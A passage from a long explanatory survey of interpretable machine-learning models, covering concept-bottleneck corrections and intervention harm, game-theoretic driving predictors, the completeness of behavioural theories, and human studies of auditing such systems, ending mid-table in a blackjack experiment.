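
### Training with corrected concepts

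Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to include corrections in training. For each example, the system replaces all the concept estimates with their labels, runs the classifier, and measures the error in its prediction. He calls the average of this error *L*_int and adds it to the usual training objective:

total = prediction error + λ_c × concept error + λ_int × *L*_int.

Any unnamed values in the side channel stay as the network computed them, so the classifier has to learn to combine correct concepts with these values. As λ_int grows, training approaches the independent method, in which the classifier learns only from correct concepts.

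He tested this on the bird task with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Some leaky models already responded well to corrections, including several that had received random corrections during training. Three others barely responded:

- a jointly trained bottleneck that used raw concept scores
- a bottleneck with 500 unnamed values alongside the concepts
- a concept embedding model trained without its usual random corrections.

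When *L*_int had a large weight, correcting more concepts made all three models more accurate. After several corrections, the model with 500 unnamed values identified more birds than the strict model did with all 22 concepts corrected. The method needs only one more run of the classifier for each example, and it increased the training time of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

He reports the same pattern on several other tasks. This is good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage. But the main experiments used species-level labels, so here too the corrections partly reveal the species.

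Espinosa Zarlenga also gives a theoretical reason to use *L*_int. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising it maximises the information about the answer that the side channel adds to the correct concepts. This is sufficiency, one of his two conditions for benign leakage. *L*_int doesn't directly enforce the other, localisation. He also warns that meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that corrections help, because that also depends on the classifier.

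### A side channel that depends on the mistake

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define intervention harm as the average prediction error after a correction minus the average error before it. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like.

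The proof uses a small system, described here with birds. Half the birds have red wings and, independently, half have long tails. The right answer is 1 if the bird has red wings, plus 10 if it has a long tail, so it can be 0, 1, 10 or 11. "Red wings" is the only named concept, and the network gets it wrong for 1% of birds.

The side channel encodes the tail value indirectly. It is 0 if the *estimated* wing value and the true tail value are the same, and 1 if they differ. The classifier infers the tail value from the side channel and the wing value it receives.

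In one example, a bird has a red wing and a short tail, and the correct prediction is 1. The network wrongly estimates 0 for "red wing". The tail value is also 0, so the side channel is 0. The classifier correctly infers a short tail but predicts 0, which is off by 1.

A user now corrects "red wing" to 1. The side channel is still 0, so the classifier's inferred tail value also changes to 1, which is wrong. The classifier predicts 11, which is off by 10.

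The squared error for this bird rises from 1 to 100, and the average over all birds rises from 0.01 to 1. If a long tail were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the average would rise to 10,000.

Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions still appear to hold. The wing value adds 1 bit of information about the answer even when we know the side channel, so localisation holds exactly. The side channel should provide the other bit. It provides about 0.92 bits, which approaches 1 as the network makes fewer mistakes.

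The theorem shows that the two conditions are not enough to make corrections safe, but it doesn't show that networks learn codes like this one. *L*_int would discourage this particular code, because once "red wing" has its correct value, the system's average error is 1, and a side channel that simply recorded the tail would reduce it to 0.

*L*_int doesn't measure the effect of partial corrections, because it tests the model only with every concept corrected. In the *c*1 + *c*2 example, the fully corrected answer is right and adds nothing to *L*_int, even though correcting only *c*1 makes the prediction worse.

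### Testing 512 orders of correction

To deal with this, Verghese and colleagues add a second loss, *L*_mono. During training, they correct a random set of concepts and then correct one more. The penalty is the amount by which the last correction increases the prediction error, or zero if the error doesn't increase. In the *c*1 + *c*2 example with squared error, correcting *c*1 first incurs a penalty of 1, and then correcting *c*2 incurs none.

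Training can reduce this penalty by changing the classifier or the side channel. Verghese and colleagues prevent it from changing the concept estimates, because it could otherwise make corrections look better by making the estimates less accurate. The method therefore has nothing to adjust in a hybrid predictor with a fixed rule and no side channel, such as one that adds *c*1 and *c*2.

The first test of both losses used artificial data with five named concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones. Five concepts can be corrected in only 120 orders, so the test covered them all. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harmful orders were more common when the answer depended more on the hidden concepts. Adding *L*_int made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but some intermediate steps still did harm. Adding *L*_mono as well removed nearly all of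 that harm in the best case.

For the bird photographs, they made 80 lists of 50 concepts each. They used the annotators' labels for each photograph instead of the species-level labels, so corrections no longer gave the model the species' standard list. For each list, they trained one model with neither loss, one with *L*_int and one with both. Every model had a side channel of 32 numbers. They couldn't test every order of 50 corrections, so they tested the same 512 random orders on all three models.

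| | *L*_int only | *L*_int and *L*_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest harm found partway, averaged over the lists | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Birds identified without corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The model with neither loss identified 77.9% of the birds, so the extra training had almost no effect on accuracy.

The harms are very small, even though the percentages in the first row are large. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species, averaged over 2,374 test photographs. An increase of 0.0054 is equivalent to that probability falling from 50% to 49.7%. With *L*_mono, the equivalent fall is from 50% to 49.98%. Both figures come from the worst points across all 512 orders, so the typical harm is smaller still.

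Verghese and colleagues count an order as harmful if the average error at any intermediate point exceeds its starting value by more than 0.00000001. The 91.2% therefore means that nearly every order has at least one point where the predictions are slightly worse on average than with no corrections, not that 91.2% of corrections worsen the prediction. The average can also hide larger increases in error for some birds if corrections reduce it for others, which matters to someone using the model on a single photograph.

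The benefits were just as small. With *L*_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error by 0.0019, equivalent to a probability rising from 50% to 50.1%. Without either loss, correcting all 50 increased the error by 0.0198, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 49%. The earlier bird experiments, by contrast, showed large gains.

At least two explanations are plausible. Each label came from one annotator, and annotators sometimes made mistakes, so some of the "corrections" were probably wrong. The models also used features from CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, so the side channel may already have contained most of the information the concepts could add.

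The second possibility also makes low harm difficult to interpret. If a classifier's predictions did not depend on its concepts at all, corrections would never make them worse, and its *L*_mono would be zero. To show that a model uses its concepts, we need to see that corrections improve its predictions, and in this experiment they hardly did.

The random orders also differ from what an expert would do, which is probably to start with the concepts that look wrong or matter most. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some of the partly corrected states may be implausible. They also found that harm was greater when the list of concepts explained less about the species. That finding is more likely to carry over to other settings, since it appeared in both the artificial and the bird data.

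### Limiting the desired speeds

Preferences usually have no correct labels to enter, but an engineer can still reject implausible values. Geiger and Straehle do this in *TGL-DP*, a version of their trajectory game learner. If a desired speed from the preference revelation net falls outside hand-written limits, TGL-DP moves it to the nearest allowed value. The solver then computes the equilibrium as before.

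The limits depend on each car's past speed and on which car the system expects to go first. Suppose Anna is driving at 25 m/s on the slip road and Ben at 30 m/s on the motorway.

| | Limits on Anna's desired speed | Limits on Ben's desired speed |
|---|---|---|
| System expects Ben to go first | 25 to 30 m/s | 28.8 to 31.2 m/s |
| System expects Anna to go first | 25 to 30 m/s | 25 to 30 m/s |

If the neural network returned an implausible 90 m/s for Anna, the system would replace it with 30 m/s. If it returned 26 m/s for Ben, the system would keep that value if it predicted that Anna would go first, and raise it to 28.8 m/s otherwise.

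To see whether this helped, we can compare TGL-DP with *TGL-D*, which lacks these rules and was the version with more prior knowledge in the earlier comparison. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres at different times into the prediction.

| | highD, TGL-D | highD, TGL-DP | HEE, TGL-D | HEE, TGL-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 s | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
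| 5 s | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 s | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

The rules reduced the error at longer horizons on both datasets, by 0.7 m on highD and 0.3 m on HEE at seven seconds. Over the first three seconds, they increased the error on HEE by about 0.1 m. The average error across the seven whole-second horizons fell by about 10% on highD and 2% on HEE.

These gains are modest and come from only 25 and 23 scenes, and Geiger and Straehle report no margins of error. The 2% improvement could easily be due to chance. They allowed changes of 4% or 20% from past speeds, depending on the case, but don't explain how they chose those figures.

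Still, the experiment shows a practical use for a named quantity. An engineer can write "a merging driver won't want to go more than 20% faster than now" because the system has a number for desired speed. The engineer couldn't write such a rule for an unnamed value inside an ordinary network, but could apply similar limits to the speeds that network predicts. Geiger and Straehle didn't test whether that would work as well.

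The limits also change what the number means. Ben's past driving is the same in both rows of the limits table, yet his "desired speed" can be 26 m/s only if the system predicts that Anna will go first. The speed a driver wants shouldn't depend on that prediction. If Ben slows down to let Anna in, the lower number describes his reaction to her better than it describes the speed he would like to drive.

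### When nobody knows the correct value

TGL-DP replaces implausible values with plausible ones, which is weaker than replacing wrong values with correct ones. To test intervenability in the usual sense, we would need to know Anna's and Ben's true desired speeds. Even then, using those speeds might not improve the forecast.

Suppose the two drivers' true desired speeds are 29 and 31 m/s, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on their own speed. They then drive at 31 and 29 m/s, respectively. The predictor assumes weights of 1 and infers that both want to drive at 30 m/s. As we saw, those preferences also lead to speeds of 31 and 29 m/s, so the forecast is exactly right.

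Anna tells the engineer that she wanted to drive at 29. The engineer enters that number, and the forecast changes to 30.3 and 28.7. Ben says he wanted 31, and entering that changes the forecast to 30.7 and 29.3. Both desired speeds are now right, but the forecast is worse than at the start. It becomes perfect again only when the engineer also changes both weights to 0.5, and drivers are unlikely to know their weights.

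If an engineer instead defined the correct desired speed as whatever value makes the solver reproduce what the driver did, corrections would improve the forecast by definition. The test would then not show whether the predictor had correctly inferred the driver's desired speed.

Independent evidence of drivers' preferred speeds would be better. The engineer could ask drivers how fast they wanted to go, or record them on an empty road, as long as their preferred speeds stay the same in traffic. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the preferences and so already knows them. Qiu and colleagues successfully corrected goals in this way, getting better forecasts from the simulated agents' true goals, though those agents behaved exactly as the solver assumed.

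If Ben's car is self-driving, it is the one driver whose preferences the engineer can know, because its desired speed is a setting. Geiger and Straehle could therefore set that speed to zero in their emergency test without asking whether zero was the true value. Anna's response still depended on preferences that the system had to infer.

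## What named quantities cost in accuracy

A predictor that must base its output on a few named quantities loses accuracy if they omit something relevant to the outcome. It may gain accuracy if they prevent overfitting to a small sample. Models of human choice are well suited to measuring both effects because researchers have fitted interpretable theories and ordinary neural networks to the same decisions.

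### How complete is a theory?

A model's error alone doesn't show how much the model has missed. As Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out, an accuracy of 55% would be a striking success for stock movements and a terrible result for the movement of the Earth. People also differ, so no model that sees only the situation can predict every choice. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure a theory's *completeness*, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the theory captures:

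completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

Suppose guessing has an error of 1.0, a theory 0.6 and the best network 0.5. If no model can do better than that network, error can fall by at most 0.5. The theory reduces it by 0.4, so it is 80% complete.

With many observations of each situation, a lookup table can estimate the lowest achievable error. In one experiment, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. A table that predicts the average answer to each lottery in the training data has a mean squared error of 65.58, while guessing the lottery's expected value gives 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a four-parameter model in which people distort probabilities and value gains and losses differently, gives 67.38. The theory achieves 95% of the table's improvement over the expected-value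 guess, so a network with the same inputs could hardly reduce the remaining error.

A model's completeness score depends on which situations the researchers choose. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play an unfamiliar game, which assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they think. The model was 68% complete for games in which no action is always worse than another, and 97% complete for games in which one action is much better than the rest against a random opponent.

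A lookup table can't predict situations that aren't in its data, so researchers often use a neural network as the benchmark instead. The network may miss some patterns too, which would make the theory look more complete than it is.

### People playing 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people, who each played 20 games against changing opponents and got no feedback between games. The study used 2,416 games, each with two actions per player. This is one of them, with the participant's payoff first.

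| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **You choose B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The readable models start with how far ahead a player thinks. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, so A is worth 23.5 on average and B 24.5. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who would mostly choose C because it pays 11 on average and D only 4.5. The expected utilities (EU) then determine how often the player chooses A:

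*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)])).

The number η measures how reliably a player picks the better action. At zero, the player chooses at random. Suppose a player believes the opponent's η is 0.1. This example leaves out risk aversion, which the fitted models include. The player expects the opponent to choose C about 66% of the time, which makes A worth 21.5 and B worth 27.5. If the player's own η is 0.1, they choose A 35% of the time, and if it is 0.3, they choose A 14% of the time.

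Conventional theories use the same parameters for every game. Zhu and colleagues built hybrids in which neural networks take the payoffs as input and set some of these parameters for each game, and the theory's formula then computes the prediction. They compared the conventional theories and the hybrids with an ordinary neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs. In the table, the errors and R² (the share of variation explained) come from the study's preprint, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), and the completeness scores come from the published version. All are for games not used in training.

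| Model | Squared error | R² | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds for both actions | 0.0875 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 0.22 | 22% |
| Level 1, fixed parameters | 0.0218 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Level 2, fixed parameters, separate belief about opponent's η | 0.0182 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Level 1, network sets η | 0.0145 | 0.84 | 91% |
| Level 2, network sets η | 0.0178 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Level 2, networks set η and the belief | 0.0109 | 0.88 | 96% |
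| Networks also set the mix of levels | 0.0096 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Ordinary network | 0.0073 | 0.92 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium scores 22% only because its score, unlike the others, is based on R² alone. Its squared error is worse than that of predicting even odds, probably because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. The same problem could affect any hybrid predictor whose symbolic step solves for an exact equilibrium.

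The best hybrid is 97% complete, but its squared error is about a third higher than the ordinary network's. Roughly 0.004 of each error is due to chance, because only about 39 people played each game, and even a model that predicted the true probabilities would have that much error. Without that part, the hybrid's error is about 0.005 and the network's about 0.003. Using named quantities reduces accuracy here, but by very little compared with what either model gets right.

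The hybrids also do better than the fixed theories partly because their formula rules out fewer outcomes. Once a network can choose any positive η for each game, the level-1 formula determines only which action is more popular, and that action's share can be anything from 50% to 100%, depending on η. This is a milder version of the problem that Haile and colleagues found with unrestricted errors.

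### What the readable parts revealed

The hybrid is less accurate than the ordinary network, but it supports a finding about people that the network doesn't. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people's abilities to respond optimally and to reason about others both depend on how complex the game is. The change in the ability to respond optimally matters more. In level-2 models, completeness is 86% with both the player's own η and the belief about the opponent fixed across games. It rises to 94% when only η varies and falls to 74% when only the belief varies. A network could have matched the fixed model by learning to output a constant, so the drop must come from the training and not from the formula.

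The researchers looked for what makes a game complex by relating the learned η to features computed from the payoffs. People respond less reliably when a game takes more steps of reasoning to solve or its payoffs vary more, and more reliably when one equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff. An index of these features explains 33% of the variation in η, and a similar index explains only 2% of the variation in beliefs about the opponent. So although η has a name, most of what the networks learned about when people make mistakes remains unexplained.

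Some independent evidence supports calling the index a measure of complexity. People took longer over games that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.21. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, that correlation was 0.23, and people also felt less sure of their choices in complex games (0.24). These correlations are weak but in the expected direction. The full hybrid's squared error on the new games was 0.0081, about half that of the best fixed theory. For the ordinary network, the preprint lists exactly the same error as in the first experiment, which looks like a copying mistake, so we can't use the new games to check whether the gap between the hybrid and the network persisted.

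Participants in these experiments could see everyone's payoffs, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes and intentions are often ambiguous in real life. A merging predictor has to infer the payoffs as well as how people respond to them, which adds a source of error.

### Separating instinct from reasoning

Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet, a hybrid of this kind, in 2016. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the state of the art for games that people play once, choosing at the same time. GameNet's first layers predict level-0 behaviour, which is what people do when they don't reason about their opponent. Its later layers compute how more sophisticated players would respond.

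D'Eon and colleagues prove that the first layers can perform strategic reasoning, which is more than their label suggests. They give weights with which those layers compute the opponent's most tempting action and respond to it. In their experiments, the first layers alone predicted about as well as a readable model with an explicit reasoning step.

ElementaryNet prevents this by discarding information before the network can use it. It turns the two players' payoffs for each outcome into a single number, such as the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their difference. In Anna and Ben's original game, when one driver goes and the other waits, the payoffs are 0 and −1. The sum is −1 whichever driver goes, so a network that receives only sums can't tell which driver got the higher payoff or work out what Ben wants. Four small networks each receive one such number per outcome,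 and the system averages their predictions. D'Eon and colleagues prove that no such average can amount to predicting a sensible opponent and responding to that prediction.

The tests of ElementaryNet used 366 games from 12 earlier studies, with 26,553 choices, and repeated the training and testing 250 times with different random splits. On its own, ElementaryNet did worse than a theory with two parameters. With one explicit step of reasoning added, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from GameNet's. Choosing the four ways of combining payoffs in advance worked about as well as learning them. Using two or three steps of reasoning made ElementaryNet substantially worse, perhaps because of overfitting.

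Cleanly separating instinct from reasoning did not measurably reduce accuracy here, but the data set is much smaller than the one Zhu and colleagues collected, and a more flexible model might predict better with data from more games. Only the division itself became easier to interpret, because the networks that turn payoffs into level-0 behaviour are still opaque.

### Coefficients beside a network

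Discrete choice models predict which of several options a person will pick, such as the train or the car. In the standard version, the multinomial logit, each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. A hybrid can keep some terms of the utility readable and let a network compute the rest:

utility of the train = −0.05 × minutes − 0.25 × euros + *N*(other features).

The first two coefficients imply that this traveller would pay €0.20 to save a minute, or €12 an hour. According to *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020), the first model of this type was Learning-MNL, which Sifringer and colleagues proposed in 2018.

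The network can dominate the readable part and make its coefficients unstable. If *N* also received the travel time, it could add 0.02 for every minute while the readable coefficient fell from −0.05 to −0.07. Every prediction would stay the same, but an hour would appear to be worth €16.80. Learning-MNL avoids this by giving the two parts no variables in common, but then the network can't represent interactions between its variables and the readable part's. If age is one of the network's inputs, for example, the model can't learn that older travellers mind long journeys more.

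*A Neural-embedded Choice Model* proposes TasteNet-MNL, in which a network sets the coefficients. It might give one traveller a coefficient of −0.04 per minute and another −0.08. The model constrains the network's outputs, partly to keep the results interpretable. A constraint could require that a longer journey never makes an option more attractive. Anyone can still read each traveller's coefficient, but finding out why two travellers differ requires examining an opaque network.

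### An equilibrium without stated costs

The examples so far combine a structure for the prediction with names for its parts. *Nash fixed point networks* have only the structure. *Three-Operator Splitting for Learning to Predict Equilibria in Convex Games* (McKenzie, Heaton and colleagues, 2024) trains them on pairs of a context, such as the weather, and the equilibrium that followed. The network learns an approximate *game gradient*, the rate at which each player's cost would change if that player changed its own action. A solver then uses the gradient to find the equilibrium, without anyone having written down a cost function.

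In the game with one speed per driver, suppose Anna and Ben are both driving at 30 m/s. The gradient might show that Anna's utility would rise at a rate of 6 per m/s if she sped up. It would be the same whether she wants to drive at 30 but also be 3 m/s faster than Ben, or wants to drive at 33 and doesn't care about the difference. The gradient is enough to predict that she will speed up, but an engineer can't read her desired speed from it. By contrast, Ling and colleagues' system, which McKenzie and colleagues call Payoff-Net, outputs a table of payoffs.

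McKenzie and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary neural network at predicting traffic on six road networks, including those of Anaheim and two parts of Berlin. Their method had the lower mean squared error on five of the six. In Anaheim, it predicted traffic to within 0.5% on 95% of roads, compared with 59% for the ordinary neural network. The ordinary neural network did slightly better by this measure on both Berlin networks.

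McKenzie and colleagues simulated traffic on real road maps. They chose how travel time depends on congestion and context, then computed the equilibria, so every simulated driver behaved exactly as the method assumes. Under that favourable condition, building an equilibrium into the model usually improved accuracy, even without named preferences. When a hybrid with named preferences beats an ordinary network, the improvement may therefore come from the equilibrium solver rather than the preferences.

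The same paper shows how a built-in assumption can reduce accuracy. Payoff-Net assumes that players randomise somewhat, as in a quantal response equilibrium. When the researchers used trained systems to play games without that randomness, Payoff-Net did worse than their own method at every size they tried, and they attribute the difference to this assumption.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that when the inputs are already meaningful, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Prospect theory's 95% and ElementaryNet's tie with GameNet both fit this view.

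*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests an "inherent tradeoff between restrictiveness and completeness." A theory is restrictive if it rules out many possible patterns of behaviour. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), researchers measure this by testing how well a theory can fit artificial data sets, and a flexible theory fits almost all of them. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports both measures because completeness alone can't distinguish a theory that captures how people behave from one that could have fitted anything.

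*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a measure that lowers a theory's score when many of its parameter values fit badly. The usual measure scores a theory only at its best parameter values. The new measure would be worth applying to a hybrid whose parameters come from a network, since the hybrid's high completeness may be due in large part to the network.

A model can be readable without being restrictive, however. The lookup table for the 50 lotteries is easy to read and 100% complete, but it rules out nothing. Evidence that restrictive theories fit less well therefore doesn't quite refute Rudin.

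The two claims conflict less than they seem to. With unlimited data and perfect training, a sufficiently flexible network can match anything a hybrid predicts, so named quantities can't improve accuracy, though they may not reduce it either. With limited data, the hybrid can be more accurate. Suppose that after *n* training examples, the theory in the first example has an error of 0.6 + 2/*n* and the network 0.5 + 20/*n*, because the network has more to learn. With 50 examples, the theory's error is 0.64 and the network's is 0.90. The errors are equal at 180 examples, and with 2,000 the network's is 0.51 and the theory's is 0.60.

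The results mostly follow this pattern. On a few dozen highway scenes, Geiger and Straehle's game learner matched or beat two neural predictors. On thousands of matrix games, the ordinary network beat every readable model. But a small sample favors a theory-based model only if the theory is roughly right. Nash equilibrium needs no training data in the matrix games because it has no parameters to fit, yet it predicted worse than even odds.

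An incomplete list of concepts reduces accuracy in a way that more data can't fix, because a strict model will keep confusing species that differ only in something the list leaves out. The tests with correct concept values showed that missing concepts can explain only part of the gap between the strict and leaky bird classifiers.

Theory may also help when there is plenty of data but conditions change. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) presents BEAST-GB, which combines machine learning with a behavioural theory called BEAST. BEAST-GB predicted choices in new experimental contexts better than direct generalisation from earlier data did, and the paper suggests that anchoring predictions on theory has potential "even in data-rich settings". The theory is only one part of the system, so this isn't evidence for a strict bottleneck. The result does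 suggest that testing on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, as is usual, can overstate how much accuracy a readable theory would lose in use.

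## Whether people find more errors in these systems

Named quantities could be worth some loss of accuracy if they helped people catch a system's mistakes, as Geiger and Straehle hoped. Testing this requires comparing how well people find errors with and without access to the named quantities. Several teams have run similar experiments, mostly with concept bottleneck models or simple formulas, with mixed results.

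### Four tasks for an auditor

An audit involves at least four tasks. For an engineer examining the merging predictor, they might be:

- *Predicting the system's output.* If Anna's desired speed rises by 3 m/s, how will the forecast for Ben change?
- *Noticing a wrong prediction.* Will Anna really merge at 33 m/s, as the system predicts?
- *Locating the fault.* If the forecast is wrong, does the error come from her desired speed, the expected order of the cars or the utility formula?
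- *Deciding whether to rely on the system.* Should a self-driving car act on this forecast?

Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. An engineer with the formula for two drivers can work out exactly how Ben's forecast depends on Anna's desired speed, but can't tell from the formula whether Anna will do what the system predicts. A passenger who watches her brake knows that the forecast was wrong, but not which part caused the error. Relying on a system whose output one can't predict can also be sensible if its record is good enough.

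People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they will use it. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict what an AI agent would do. Those who saw its policy as a decision tree answered significantly more questions correctly than those who read a text description, yet people preferred the text. However, people with little computer science experience predicted better with one version of the text than with the tree.

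### Why catching more errors isn't enough

Suppose a system makes 100 predictions and 20 are wrong. Two groups of auditors check all 100 and flag the ones they think are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions flagged, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right predictions flagged, out of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |

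Group B catches more errors, but it also flags three times as many correct predictions. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong predictions from the readiness to flag anything at all. It measures the ability by

*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate),

a formula that *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies to people looking for hazards in pictures. *Z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For group A, this gives 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. If group A became as ready to flag as group B, and so flagged 30% of the right predictions, the theory implies that it would catch about 84% of the wrong ones.

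We might still prefer group B's flags. Group B misses four errors, compared with group A's eight, but raises 16 more false alarms. That is better overall if a missed error is worse than four false alarms, as it probably is for a self-driving car. But in that case, it would be better still to ask group A to flag more freely.

A person's criterion is the amount of evidence they need before they reject a prediction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI assistance can miss a change in this criterion because they usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two ways a detailed record of a system's steps could affect an overseer. A convincing record could make errors harder to tell from sound work, or a long one could simply make the overseer more suspicious. The overseers in that study are language models, but a display of named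 quantities could plausibly affect people in either way.

### Apartment prices with visible weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and wrote down their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the formula's weights, and others saw only its predicted prices. The formula used either two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, so only the presentation of the model differed.

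In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. Both groups would have done better by following the predictions more closely, because their model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

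The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. People who could see this weight were well placed to spot the problem, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who couldn't see it. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price.

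On ordinary apartments, people who saw the eight-feature formula departed further from its predictions than the other groups did, and those who saw the two-feature formula departed about as far as people with the hidden eight-feature model. The visible weights therefore seem to have made people worse at recognising when to depart from the model, rather than more trusting of it in general.

The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the visible weights no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and some of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at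 correcting the price if they saw no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared if they saw one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were busy with the model's weights overlooked the apartment itself. This explanation fits all four experiments, though each used only two unusual apartments, and the participants had no special knowledge of property. It also suggests that warning people about unusual inputs and asking for their own estimate first could be easy remedies.

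The weights did help the researchers design the test. They had seen the weight on bathrooms, so they knew the model would make a mistake on an apartment with too many of them. A readable formula can therefore help someone look for possible failures in advance, even if it distracts someone who has to judge one apartment after another.

### How many concepts people can use

The apartment formula had at most eight features, whereas Koh and colleagues' bird classifier uses 112 concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people cope as the number of concepts grows. They recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups saw explanations that used 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. These participants marked which concepts were present in each photograph, and the interface added up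 the weights to score each of four possible scene types. The remaining participants saw ten example images for each scene type instead.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 57% | 64% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60% |

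Guessing would get 25%. For the three concept groups, the last column treats the scene type that scored highest, given the concepts a participant marked, as that participant's answer. The formula was easy to apply, and the researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the model's actual output. Anyone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so the shortfall of about 36 points comes entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts.

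The advantage over example images is small, and scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. The study left out photographs for which the explanation was wrong, so it can't show whether people would notice a faulty explanation.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people how many concepts they would like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend using no more than 32. That limit seems high, since the share of concepts that people recognised already fell by 11 percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts.

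### When people make the corrections

The experiments that showed large benefits from correcting concepts took the correct values from stored labels. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made the corrections. The participants included 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who each judged ten photographs of either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. Participants could adjust each concept with a slider and see the new diagnosis.

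Seven of the 12 people used the sliders. They made 93 adjustments, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Those who used the sliders were right on 78.6% of the photographs, compared with 78.0% for the others. An experiment with 12 people could detect only a very large difference. Because everyone saw the concepts, the experiment also can't show whether seeing them helped.

In about half of the changes, participants moved a concept to an intermediate value or changed it more than once, which suggests that they were unsure or testing how the model would respond, not simply correcting an error. The changes mostly left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses generally didn't improve. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections to concepts predicted from knee x-rays worked better, but the simulation always used the right value and started with the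 most helpful concepts. A doctor has to choose which concept to change and may disagree with the label.

When participants changed concepts on a photograph, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% when they didn't. Since the model was right 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped people trust it to the right degree. That doesn't follow, because the overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether people agreed with the correct diagnoses. If the model is right on seven of ten photographs, a person who agrees with only those seven gets all ten right. A person who agrees with four of the correct diagnoses and all three wrong ones also agrees 70% of the time, but gets only four right. People may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

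The second experiment had 104 blackjack players, most of them university staff or students. One model chose the best move in 99% of test cases, and a deliberately weakened model chose it in 81%. The concepts described the cards, such as their total value. The table shows how often players chose the best move.

| | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
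| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

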